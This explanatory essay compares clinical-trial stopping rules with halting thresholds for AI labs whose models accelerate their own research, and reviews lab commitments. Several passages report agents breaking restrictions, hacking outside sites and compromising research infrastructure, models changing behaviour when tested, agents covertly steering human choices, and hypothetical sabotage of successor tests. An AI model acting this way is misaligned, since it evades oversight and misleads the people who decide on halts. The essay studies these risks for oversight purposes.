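# Stopping rules set in advance for AI systems that speed up their own development

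## What a stopping rule is, and what AI labs would be stopping

A stopping rule states, before anyone knows the results of a piece of work, what evidence will halt the work, who decides, and what the halt covers. Medical researchers have written such rules into clinical trials for half a century. A trial that compares a new drug with a placebo produces data for years, and its researchers must decide beforehand how many extra deaths would make it wrong to continue. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar problem. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use their own models to do a large part of the work of developing the next ones. A stopping rule for that work would set in advance the point at which some of it must stop.

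### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who called the first "ultraintelligent" machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

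Some writers use the term more narrowly. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The wider sense suits stopping rules better, because a rule that applied only once people were no longer involved would come too late.

Under either definition, people often run together three different things:

- **AI that helps human researchers.** A person decides what to try, and a model supplies code, finds bugs or explains a result.
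- **AI that runs research under human direction.** A person sets the question and the measure of success. Agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster, then design the experiments, run them and interpret what comes back.
- **AI that designs its successor unaided.** The system also chooses the goals, trains the next model and judges whether it is good enough.

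An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how far directed research can go. Two human researchers and a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored by how much of the gap between a poor and an ideal result they closed. The humans closed about 23% in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all of their experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

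In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a related distinction based on who validates an improvement. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, the system improved against a fixed outside standard while people audited the outcome. They reserve the term "open-ended" self-improvement for systems that also change the standard for what counts as better, and they found little work of that kind. Their survey could not cover the labs' unpublished work, which is probably the most advanced.

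A stopping rule triggered only by full autonomy could miss much of the danger. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

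### Where the labs stand in late 2026

AI systems at the leading labs now routinely do directed research, but not unaided research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share had passed 90% by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. According to Anthropic figures cited in the report, Claude completed most of the task from a high-level request in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but did not work fully autonomously in any part that the company measured.

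In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks assigned by people, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The intern still needs a good deal of help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

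The same unevenness appears in a smaller project. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, the core contributors rated AI's autonomy in their own work on a five-level scale. They gave it level 4 for running experiments and deployment, but level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

People disagree about how much this amounts to. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code is a sign of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". He has a point about the code figures. If writing code takes 40% of the effort in a project and a model makes it instantaneous, the other 60% remains, so the project runs only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic also acknowledges that lines of code overstate the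 productivity gain. The growth in AI-led work, which Anthropic disclosed after he spoke, is harder to dismiss, though it depends on how the company classified the work.

### The seven parts of a stopping rule

A drug trial shows what a complete stopping rule contains. Suppose a company tests a pill meant to prevent second heart attacks. As the trial's sponsor, the company pays for the trial and is responsible for it. For four years, 3,000 patients take the pill and another 3,000 take a placebo. The sponsor hopes the pill will reduce deaths, but it might increase them.

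| Part | What it settles | In the heart trial |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What the investigators count | Deaths from any cause |
| Baseline | What they compare the count with | Deaths in the placebo group over the same period |
| Boundary | The value that the measurement must cross | An excess of deaths in the pill group, written into the protocol as a number |
| Schedule of looks | When someone examines the data | Three interim looks, after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the expected deaths |
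| Decider | Who sees the results and judges them | A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, which advises the sponsor |
| Action | What the halt covers | Patients stop taking the pill and nobody new joins; doctors go on following those already treated |
| Restart condition | What the sponsor must show before work resumes | An explanation of the deaths and a safer dose, which the ethics board and the regulator accept |

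A rule that lacks one of these parts leaves room for argument just when a halt may be needed. Without a schedule, a drug trial's sponsor can choose to check the results only when they favor the drug. Checking often creates a different problem, because chance alone will eventually carry the count across a fixed boundary, though trial statisticians have methods for handling this. The designer of a rule must also trade off false alarms, in which a halt is called although the true value has not crossed the boundary, against late halts, which come some time after it has.

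The labs' public statements cover some of the seven parts. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These are a boundary, a restart condition and a decider, but Anthropic doesn't supply them. OpenAI promises to "respond appropriately", if necessary by slowing or stopping development or deployment, if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It names possible actions but doesn't say what it will measure, what threshold would require action, or who will decide. OpenAI has therefore committed to making a decision later, most of which a stopping rule would settle in advance.

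The action also determines the type of threshold. Crossing a warning threshold calls for more safeguards or closer scrutiny while work continues, whereas crossing a halting threshold requires the work to stop. In the heart trial, the committee might ask for monthly reports after a small excess of deaths and take patients off the pill after a larger one. Published lab policies are easy to misread because readers can't tell from an alarming name for a capability level what happens when a model reaches it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, as defined in the company's own safety policy. The company moved work on Astra into higher-security computing environments and continued it, so "critical" functioned as a warning threshold in that case.

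### What a lab could halt

"Stopping" can mean very different things at an AI lab. The narrowest halt ends a single agent's run. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. A lab can also hold back a public release or withdraw a model from internal use by its staff and its other agents. It can decline to start a training run, stop one under way, or refuse to scale up an experiment or build further on a saved version of a model. The broadest halt would cover all research aimed at more capable systems.

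Most of a drug's danger to the public comes after it goes on sale, so a regulator can control most of the risk by withholding approval. With recursive self-improvement, a large part of the risk comes before release. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do harm while working inside the lab. It could tamper with the data used to train the next model, steer safety research into dead ends, or sabotage the tests that would reveal a flaw in its successor. Each generation might then inherit the previous one's misalignment and have greater abilities. Nobody has observed such a cycle, but some of its ingredients have appeared. Agents at the leading labs have broken through restrictions and tried to hack outside companies and government websites. If the cycle is possible, a rule that halts only releases would leave the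 suspect model at work inside the lab, where it could shape its successors.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that the effect of a halt depends heavily on what it covers. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service on which it ran training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers found other uses for the machines, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall.

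Whether such a shift defeats the rule's purpose depends on the danger the rule addresses. Moving the work to weaker models is a reasonable outcome if the worry is one model's skill at hacking. But if the worry is the overall pace of self-improvement, a halt on one model would let most of the work continue, so the rule would have to cover computing power or a whole class of research.

### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

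The sponsor of a drug trial profits if the drug works, which is the main reason for letting outsiders judge the accumulating results. A lab has at least as strong an interest in carrying on. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. A lab's interest in continuing also grows as automation advances. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps set the pace; Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, removing the next human step then brings a bigger gain than removing the previous one did. The longer a lab waits, the more it therefore gives up by halting, which is a reason to agree on the rule early.

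Evidence also arrives gradually in both clinical trials and AI research. No single result settles the matter, and there is always a case for waiting for one more. The harm done in the meantime may be irreversible. Patients may die while a trial committee waits, and a lab that waits too long may have trained several generations of models on work it can no longer trust.

The comparison is weaker for the baseline. The heart trial has a placebo group, so anything else that changes during the four years affects both groups alike. A lab has no second copy of itself that does research without AI, so it has to compare its present with its past. A natural measurement would be the acceleration factor, the current rate of AI capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI research, but other things have changed since then. OpenAI found that experiments per researcher reached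 a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents spread, but it noted that its available computing power had also grown significantly, and its figures don't separate the two causes.

The research also has no planned end. The heart trial's statisticians set the stopping boundary knowing roughly how many deaths to expect and how many times they will check the data. A lab goes from one model to the next with no final check planned, so each further check adds to the chance of a false alarm.

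Halting a heart trial makes its patients safer whatever other companies do, but the effect of a halt at an AI lab depends on its competitors, which can continue towards the same hazard and perhaps take the lead. For this reason, Anthropic argues that a pause by a single lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. It adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

The biggest difference from a clinical trial is that an AI system can influence its own test results. Trial designers keep patients from knowing whether they have the drug or the placebo, so that expectation cannot affect the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.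 AI agents also build some of the tests and summarise the findings, and they can sway the people who make the decisions. In an Anthropic experiment that the same report cites, participants, 86% of the time, chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour.

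## How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical statisticians developed most of today's stopping boundaries between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the more often researchers check a trial's results, the more likely they are to be misled by chance.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Statisticians often express the difference between two groups of patients as a Z-value, which is the difference divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If a drug has no effect, Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result outside those limits statistically significant, and so accept a 5% risk of a false positive.

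That risk applies to a single test. Suppose that researchers test the data five times as the results come in, and stop as soon as Z passes 1.96 in either direction. A useless drug then has five chances to look effective or harmful. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of the effect in 1969, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, set out the figures for cancer researchers:

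| Number of looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests at the 5% significance level would give at least one false positive about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). For five looks at one trial's data, the figure is lower because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. But the chance of a false positive still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

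Pocock described a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 teams had analysed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 teams that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Three boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the risk of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. With five looks and boundaries c₁ to c₅, a designer needs values for which, if the drug has no effect:

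P(|Z₁| ≥ c₁ or |Z₂| ≥ c₂ or … or |Z₅| ≥ c₅) = 0.05

One equation is not enough to determine five numbers, so the designer must also decide how strict the early looks should be compared with the late ones. Three ways of doing this became standard.

Pocock used the same boundary at every look. For five looks, that boundary is 2.41, which corresponds to testing at the 1.58% level each time.

O'Brien and Fleming made the boundary very strict at first and lowered it at each later look, with cₖ = 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that this is equivalent to stopping when the average difference multiplied by the amount of data passes a fixed value. Because there is little data early on, only a very large difference can stop the trial then.

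Haybittle and Peto chose a high boundary for every interim look and kept the ordinary 1.96 for the last. Z exceeds 3.5 by chance in about one in 2,000 tests, so four looks at that boundary add less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall risk. Some trials instead use a significance level of 0.001, a boundary of about 3.29.

The values below follow the formulas and constants in DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*.

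| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.50 |
| 5 (final) | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The choice of boundary can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock gave the example of a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations, with five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, which gives a Z of 2.06. That falls short of Pocock's boundary, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive". It would have passed either of the other two boundaries. A team that could pick its boundary after seeing the data could therefore have reported either conclusion.

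Many trials use O'Brien and Fleming's version, which requires stronger evidence to stop early. Early results are less reliable because the first patients to enrol may not resemble later ones, and a handful of deaths can produce a large Z by luck. The final boundary is also close to 1.96, so the trial needs few extra patients to make up for the interim looks.

### How a committee can add an unplanned look

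These methods assume that the looks are evenly spaced and that their number is known from the start. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* notes that McPherson wanted the protocol to specify both the number and the timing of looks. In practice, committees find it hard to keep to such a schedule.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients and planned seven looks at the data, using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look, the test statistic Z reached 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after much discussion the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the monitoring committee had met according to the calendar, so the looks did not fall after equal numbers of deaths, as the boundaries assumed. They also asked what would have happened to the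 boundaries if the committee had wanted an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets answered with the spending function, which treats the 5% risk as a budget. Let t be the fraction of the trial's information collected so far; in a trial that counts deaths, this is roughly the deaths observed divided by the deaths expected by the end. The function α(t) gives the part of the budget that the trial may have used by then. It starts at zero and reaches 0.05 when t = 1. Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

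- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Halfway through the trial, the O'Brien–Fleming type has allowed only a 0.56% risk of a false positive, compared with 3.1% for the Pocock type.

Suppose a committee using the O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function meets at the halfway point, then calls an unplanned meeting when 60% of the expected deaths have occurred. Between the two meetings, α(t) has risen by 0.58 percentage points to 1.14%, and the new look may use that increase. The statistician sets the boundary so that a useless drug would have a 0.58% chance of crossing for the first time at this look. The committee can add a look because the calculation depends on the looks already taken and the data in hand, not on how many looks will follow.

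A committee could abuse this freedom by meeting more often when the results approach the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with the two functions above, the overall risk changes very little even if the committee more than doubles the number of looks in response to a strong trend. With a badly chosen function, a committee determined to exploit it could double the risk.

The method still needs an estimate of the total information the trial will collect, because t is the fraction of that total collected so far. An AI lab can't make that estimate for open-ended research, so it can't use the method there.

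### Why harm boundaries are easier to cross

A trial usually needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Doctors may give a drug to millions of people after a trial claims benefit, whereas stopping for harm only requires enough doubt that it would be wrong to keep exposing volunteers. Stopping too late can kill patients, though a false alarm may keep a useful drug out of medicine. The argument is strongest in prevention trials, where the participants are healthy and have the most to lose.

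A rule can make it too easy to stop a trial for harm. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) points out that a harm is hard to judge without knowing the benefit that might justify it. A halt on thin evidence may also fail to persuade anyone. If doctors already prescribe the drug, they may keep doing so, and more people could die outside the trial than the halt saved inside it.

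### A Bayesian rule for a trial with no control group

Early trials of cancer drugs often give every patient the drug. With no placebo group, the designers compare the rate of severe side effects with a rate they consider acceptable. Many use Bayesian statistics, starting with a probability distribution for the true rate, called the prior, and updating it as patients are treated. The trial stops when the probability that the true rate is above the acceptable rate passes a set level.

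Suppose a trial has 25 patients, and severe side effects in up to 20% of them would be acceptable. The designers choose a Beta(1, 4) prior for the rate of severe side effects, which has a mean of 20% and carries as much weight as five patients' results. After s severe side effects in n patients, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 4 + n − s). The designers decide to halt the trial if this distribution gives a probability above 90% that the true rate exceeds 20%.

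After five patients, two severe side effects give a probability of 74%, so the trial continues. Three give 91%, so it halts. The same calculation at later looks produces a table that the doctors can pin to the wall:

| Patients treated | Halt if this many had severe side effects | Probability that the true rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 96% |
| 15 | 6 | 93% |
| 20 | 7 | 91% |

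Each additional look still raises the chance of a false alarm, even though the probability calculated after 10 patients is the same whether or not anyone checked after five. This rule halts about 14% of trials if the true rate is exactly 20%, and about 79% if it is 40%. Designers normally work out these figures before the trial and adjust the 90% level until they can accept the risks of halting needlessly and of failing to halt when they should.

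The prior also needs scrutiny. Suppose a confident sponsor chose one with the same mean but the weight of 20 patients. Three severe side effects among the first five patients would then give a probability of only 81%, and the trial would continue. The 20% standard usually comes from past patients, and Ciolino and colleagues warn that the disease and its side effects may have changed since then.

### Monitoring without a fixed number of looks

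"Anytime-valid" methods let researchers check the results after every observation, for as long as they like, without raising the risk of a false positive above the stated limit. The idea goes back to the mathematician Jean Ville in the 1930s, and statisticians have developed it rapidly over the past decade.

The method works like a bet. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate of severe side effects is 20%. One suitable bet doubles the money after each patient with a severe side effect and multiplies it by 0.75 after each patient without one. If the true rate is 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. Ville proved that a bettor in a fair game who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A trial that halts when the imaginary bettor reaches $20 therefore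 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if it runs forever.

Five severe side effects among the first six patients would bring the stake to $24 and halt the trial. After 10 patients, stopping would take six severe side effects, and after 20 it would take nine, compared with five and seven under the Bayesian rule above. This rule requires more partly because it has a lower false-alarm rate and partly because it allows unlimited looks at the data. When only five looks are planned, a method designed for five can detect a real harm sooner.

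This suits work with no planned end, such as a lab's successive models, better than a spending function does. But the guarantee holds only if the bet is fair when nothing is wrong, and a lab's shifting baseline could make it unfair.

### CAST: a harm that few people expected

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to test whether those two drugs and a third, moricizine, saved lives.

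The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial planned to enrol 4,400 patients and hoped to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators designed the statistical test to detect only benefit. The data monitoring committee met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and added a boundary for harm as strict as the one for benefit. The committee called the harm boundary advisory and did not expect to need it.

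In September 1988 the committee saw its first results, which showed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The tables labelled the groups only X and Y, and the committee chose not to learn which was which. The 22 deaths were about 5% of the number expected over the whole trial, so the committee decided to wait six months.

By late January 1989 the gap had widened, and the trial's coordinating centre alerted the sponsor. The committee learned on March 2 that the patients taking the drugs were the ones dying. It asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths, then met on April 16 and 17. The results had crossed the harm boundary. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures for encainide and flecainide:

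| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 | 9 | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 | 22 | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The committee recommended stopping both drugs and told the sponsor the same day. DeMets and Friedman report that 15% of the expected events had been observed by then, while DeMets and Lan put the figure below 10%. The difference probably comes from the expected total, which fell from 425 to 300 during the trial because fewer placebo patients died than expected.

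The trial kept testing moricizine because few patients had taken it and its early results were slightly favourable. The first two weeks of treatment had lacked a placebo group, and the investigators added one. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during their first two weeks, and the committee recommended stopping moricizine too.

With hindsight, the September 1988 figures had already crossed the harm boundary, but they were incomplete. Late reports from the clinics changed the count for that date from 3 against 19 to 10 against 22, which did not cross the boundary. Stopping in September would have been right, but the decision would have relied on data that soon weakened. DeMets and Friedman concluded that the committee and a fast supply of data must be in place before the first patient enrols.

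CAST also shows the danger of relying on a convenient measurement. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so anyone monitoring only those would have seen a success. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that many doctors interpreted the halt too broadly, applying the finding to heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

### The Women's Health Initiative: weighing several outcomes

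A hormone pill can prevent one disease and cause another, so a boundary on a single outcome may stop a trial that is doing more good than harm. The Women's Health Initiative faced this problem when it tested estrogen plus progestin in 16,608 postmenopausal women. Its investigators hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease but worried they would cause breast cancer.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the statisticians wrote the rule. They showed the committee's members invented results and asked which would justify stopping. Based on the answers, they required both that the results for a particular disease cross its harm boundary and that a "global index" indicate overall harm. The index counted each woman's first serious event from a fixed list: heart disease, stroke,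 a blood clot in the lung, three cancers, hip fracture or death from another cause.

The trial used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, with an overall false-positive risk of 5% for benefit and 10% for harm. Breast cancer was the main safety concern, so its boundary used the full 10%. The other diseases shared a 10% risk, which made their individual boundaries much stricter. The index needed only a Z below −1.0 because it served as a second check.

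Early in 2000, the results suggested that the hormones were raising the risk of heart disease, stroke and blood clots. No disease had crossed its stopping boundary, so the trial continued. But the committee recommended informing the participants, and repeated the recommendation in 2001, which in practice gave the trial a warning stage before it was halted.

The tenth look used data up to February 28, 2002:

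| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Z | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 1.89 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 2.73 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

Both conditions were met. To guard against a chance finding, the statisticians repeated the analysis with data up to April 30. The Z statistic for breast cancer was less extreme, at −2.92, but still beyond the boundary. On May 31 the committee recommended stopping the trial about three years early, and the sponsor agreed.

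The trial stopped because of two choices made years earlier. First, the plan treated breast cancer differently from the other diseases. If it hadn't, the Z of −3.19 for breast cancer would have fallen just short of the −3.25 boundary. Second, the statisticians gave less weight to cancers in the early years because they assumed that hormones take time to cause them. Without that weighting, the Z was −2.05, and the trial would have continued. The looser 10% standard made less difference at this interim analysis, since −3.19 would also have crossed the plan's boundary for a benefit in heart disease, which was 2.68 (ignoring sign).

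The same weighting also obscured the early rise in heart disease, which the designers had not expected. After another trial reported a similar rise in 1998, the committee asked for unweighted figures as well. Fixing the analysis in advance prevented anyone from choosing a method to suit the results, but it also built in the designers' mistakes.

Doctors still debate whom the result applies to. Most of the women had begun treatment long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports that later analyses suggest a different balance of risks for younger women.

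### Why trials that stop early exaggerate

A trial is most likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance adds to a real effect. If the trial stops at that point, its results include the part due to chance, so trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate how well a treatment works.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but were not stopped early. The relative risk in the trials that stopped early was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, those that stopped early would typically have reported a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the full-length trials showed no statistically significant benefit.

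Bassler and colleagues found that, after accounting for the number of events, trials with a formal stopping rule still exaggerated the treatment effect. A stopping boundary limits how often a useless drug appears to work, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect. The large overestimates came from trials with fewer than 500 events, and most trials stopped early have far fewer. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a review of 143 such trials, found a median of 66 events.

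The comparison may be flawed, because some of the trials that ran on may have done so only because their early results were unlucky. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* cites theoretical work finding that the average across all trials, including those stopped early, is "essentially unbiased", although the trials that stop early can still exaggerate the benefit. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided the problem by simulating a million trials in which they knew the true effect. In the typical small trial that stopped early, the true benefit was about two-thirds of the observed one. Fewer than 1% of those trials favoured a treatment that was actually harmful, so the direction of the observed effect was nearly always correct.

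The same selection affects halts for harm. A measurement that has just crossed a boundary will tend to look milder when repeated, as the breast cancer figure did in 2002. Restart conditions should allow for this, because chance alone would often produce a somewhat better second reading.

### Rules or guidelines

Many trial statisticians call their stopping boundaries guidelines. DeMets and Lan argue that a committee has to weigh factors that a single Z-value doesn't capture. For example, a drug might delay the onset of AIDS enough to cross the boundary for benefit while deaths rise. Researchers may also report a danger from another trial, or the data may be incomplete, as in CAST. Ciolino and colleagues advise against binding rules for halting a trial that seems unlikely to succeed, because such rules would force a stop regardless of other information.

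A committee that continues a trial past a benefit boundary makes a false positive less likely, because it is asking for more evidence than the plan required. Continuing past a harm boundary is more dangerous, because each further month may injure patients.

The argument for holding committees more tightly to the boundary is that discretion lets people's expectations influence the decision. Nearly everyone involved in CAST had expected the drugs to work, and people with such expectations can find a reason to doubt almost any early result. A binding harm boundary would have halted the trial in September 1988, about seven months before it actually stopped. Pocock accepted that the final decision would always be subjective, but he wanted statistical evidence to be a primary factor in it and thought a purely informal approach left the validity of a trial's conclusions uncertain. Anderson and colleagues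 add that a plan fixed in advance makes it harder for people with strong beliefs or special interests to distort the findings.

The second hormone trial in the Women's Health Initiative shows how much a stopping guideline leaves to judgment. It tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women. In late 2003 the test statistic (Z) for stroke was −2.54, close to its boundary of −2.79, and the global index of harms and benefits was neutral. The monitoring committee could not agree on whether to continue. The sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, convened a separate group to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, although no result had crossed a boundary. The institute was a public body that did not sell hormone pills, but a company that sold them would have been equally free to continue the trial.

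## The case for fixed halting thresholds announced in advance

A company that sells the product it is testing has a reason to play down a worrying result. Advocates of fixed thresholds argue that this reason is strongest when a lab is close to a breakthrough, which is also when a halt may matter most. They want labs to choose and publish a halting threshold well before that point.

### Why the promise has to come early

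Suppose a lab expects to lose 100 units of value if its work causes a disaster, and to gain 1 unit from another three months of work. It should then halt once it puts the risk of disaster above 1%. Two years later the lab is ahead of its rivals and another three months is worth 10 units, so the same reasoning supports a halt only above 10%. Evidence of a 5% risk would have stopped the lab before but no longer does, although nobody has learned anything reassuring since. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looks best beforehand is no longer the one the planner wants to follow when the time comes. The real gap may be wider, since most victims of a disaster would be outside the lab, and a company can leave their losses out of its calculations.

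While the breakthrough is far off, people can agree on a halting rule they would fight over later, because nobody yet knows whom it will hurt. No team has a finished model that a halt would keep from release, and no lab knows whether it will be ahead or behind when the halt comes.

Publishing the threshold also makes it harder for a lab to back out. Employees, journalists and regulators can compare the number with what the lab does, so a lab that changes its mind has to do so publicly. The lab's engineers also learn which safeguards they must have ready, and by roughly what level of capability.

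A drawback of fixed thresholds is that people who decide later may know more, and a rule that prevents their wishes from affecting the decision may also prevent the use of their knowledge. Advocates accept this because even sincere people, such as the doctors in the CAST heart trial, find it hard to separate what they know from what they want.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023. Under such a policy, a lab states which dangerous abilities would require which protections, and stops scaling up its models if the protections aren't ready. Anthropic published the first one that month. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk after safeguards was above "medium", or develop it further if that risk was above "high". METR's *Common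 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features the labs' policies share.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly made a version of the promise. Each would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company set its own level, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Several signatories had published nothing by the deadline. In its progress report for Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited the framework it had issued five months before Seoul.

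Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the idea its usual name, the "if-then commitment", in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer commits that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay its work if they are not. Karnofsky's main example was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty can still agree on what to do if it arrives, which makes the conditional promise easier to get than a pause today.

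The conditions have lasted better than the promised responses. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped its ban on releasing models above "medium" risk and allowed the release of "High" models that had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI kept an instruction to halt at the top level, which it now calls "Critical". In February 2026 Anthropic, which Karnofsky had joined by then, gave up its promise to pause unilaterally and turned to published risk reports.

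### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains what is probably the most explicit halting threshold that any leading lab has published for recursive self-improvement. It defines the Critical level as fully automated AI research and development, and gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is meant to give early notice, and the lagging indicator to confirm a speed-up that has already happened. Set against the seven parts of a stopping rule, the text provides the following:

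| Part | What OpenAI has written |
|---|---|
| Measurement | A model's ability as a researcher (leading), or the time a new generation of models takes (lagging) |
| Baseline | For the lagging indicator, "equivalent progress in 2024" |
| Boundary | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generational gain in one fifth of the 2024 time, "sustainably for several months" |
| Schedule of looks | Tests before each covered deployment, and at a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
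| Decider | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee |
| Action | "halt further development" |
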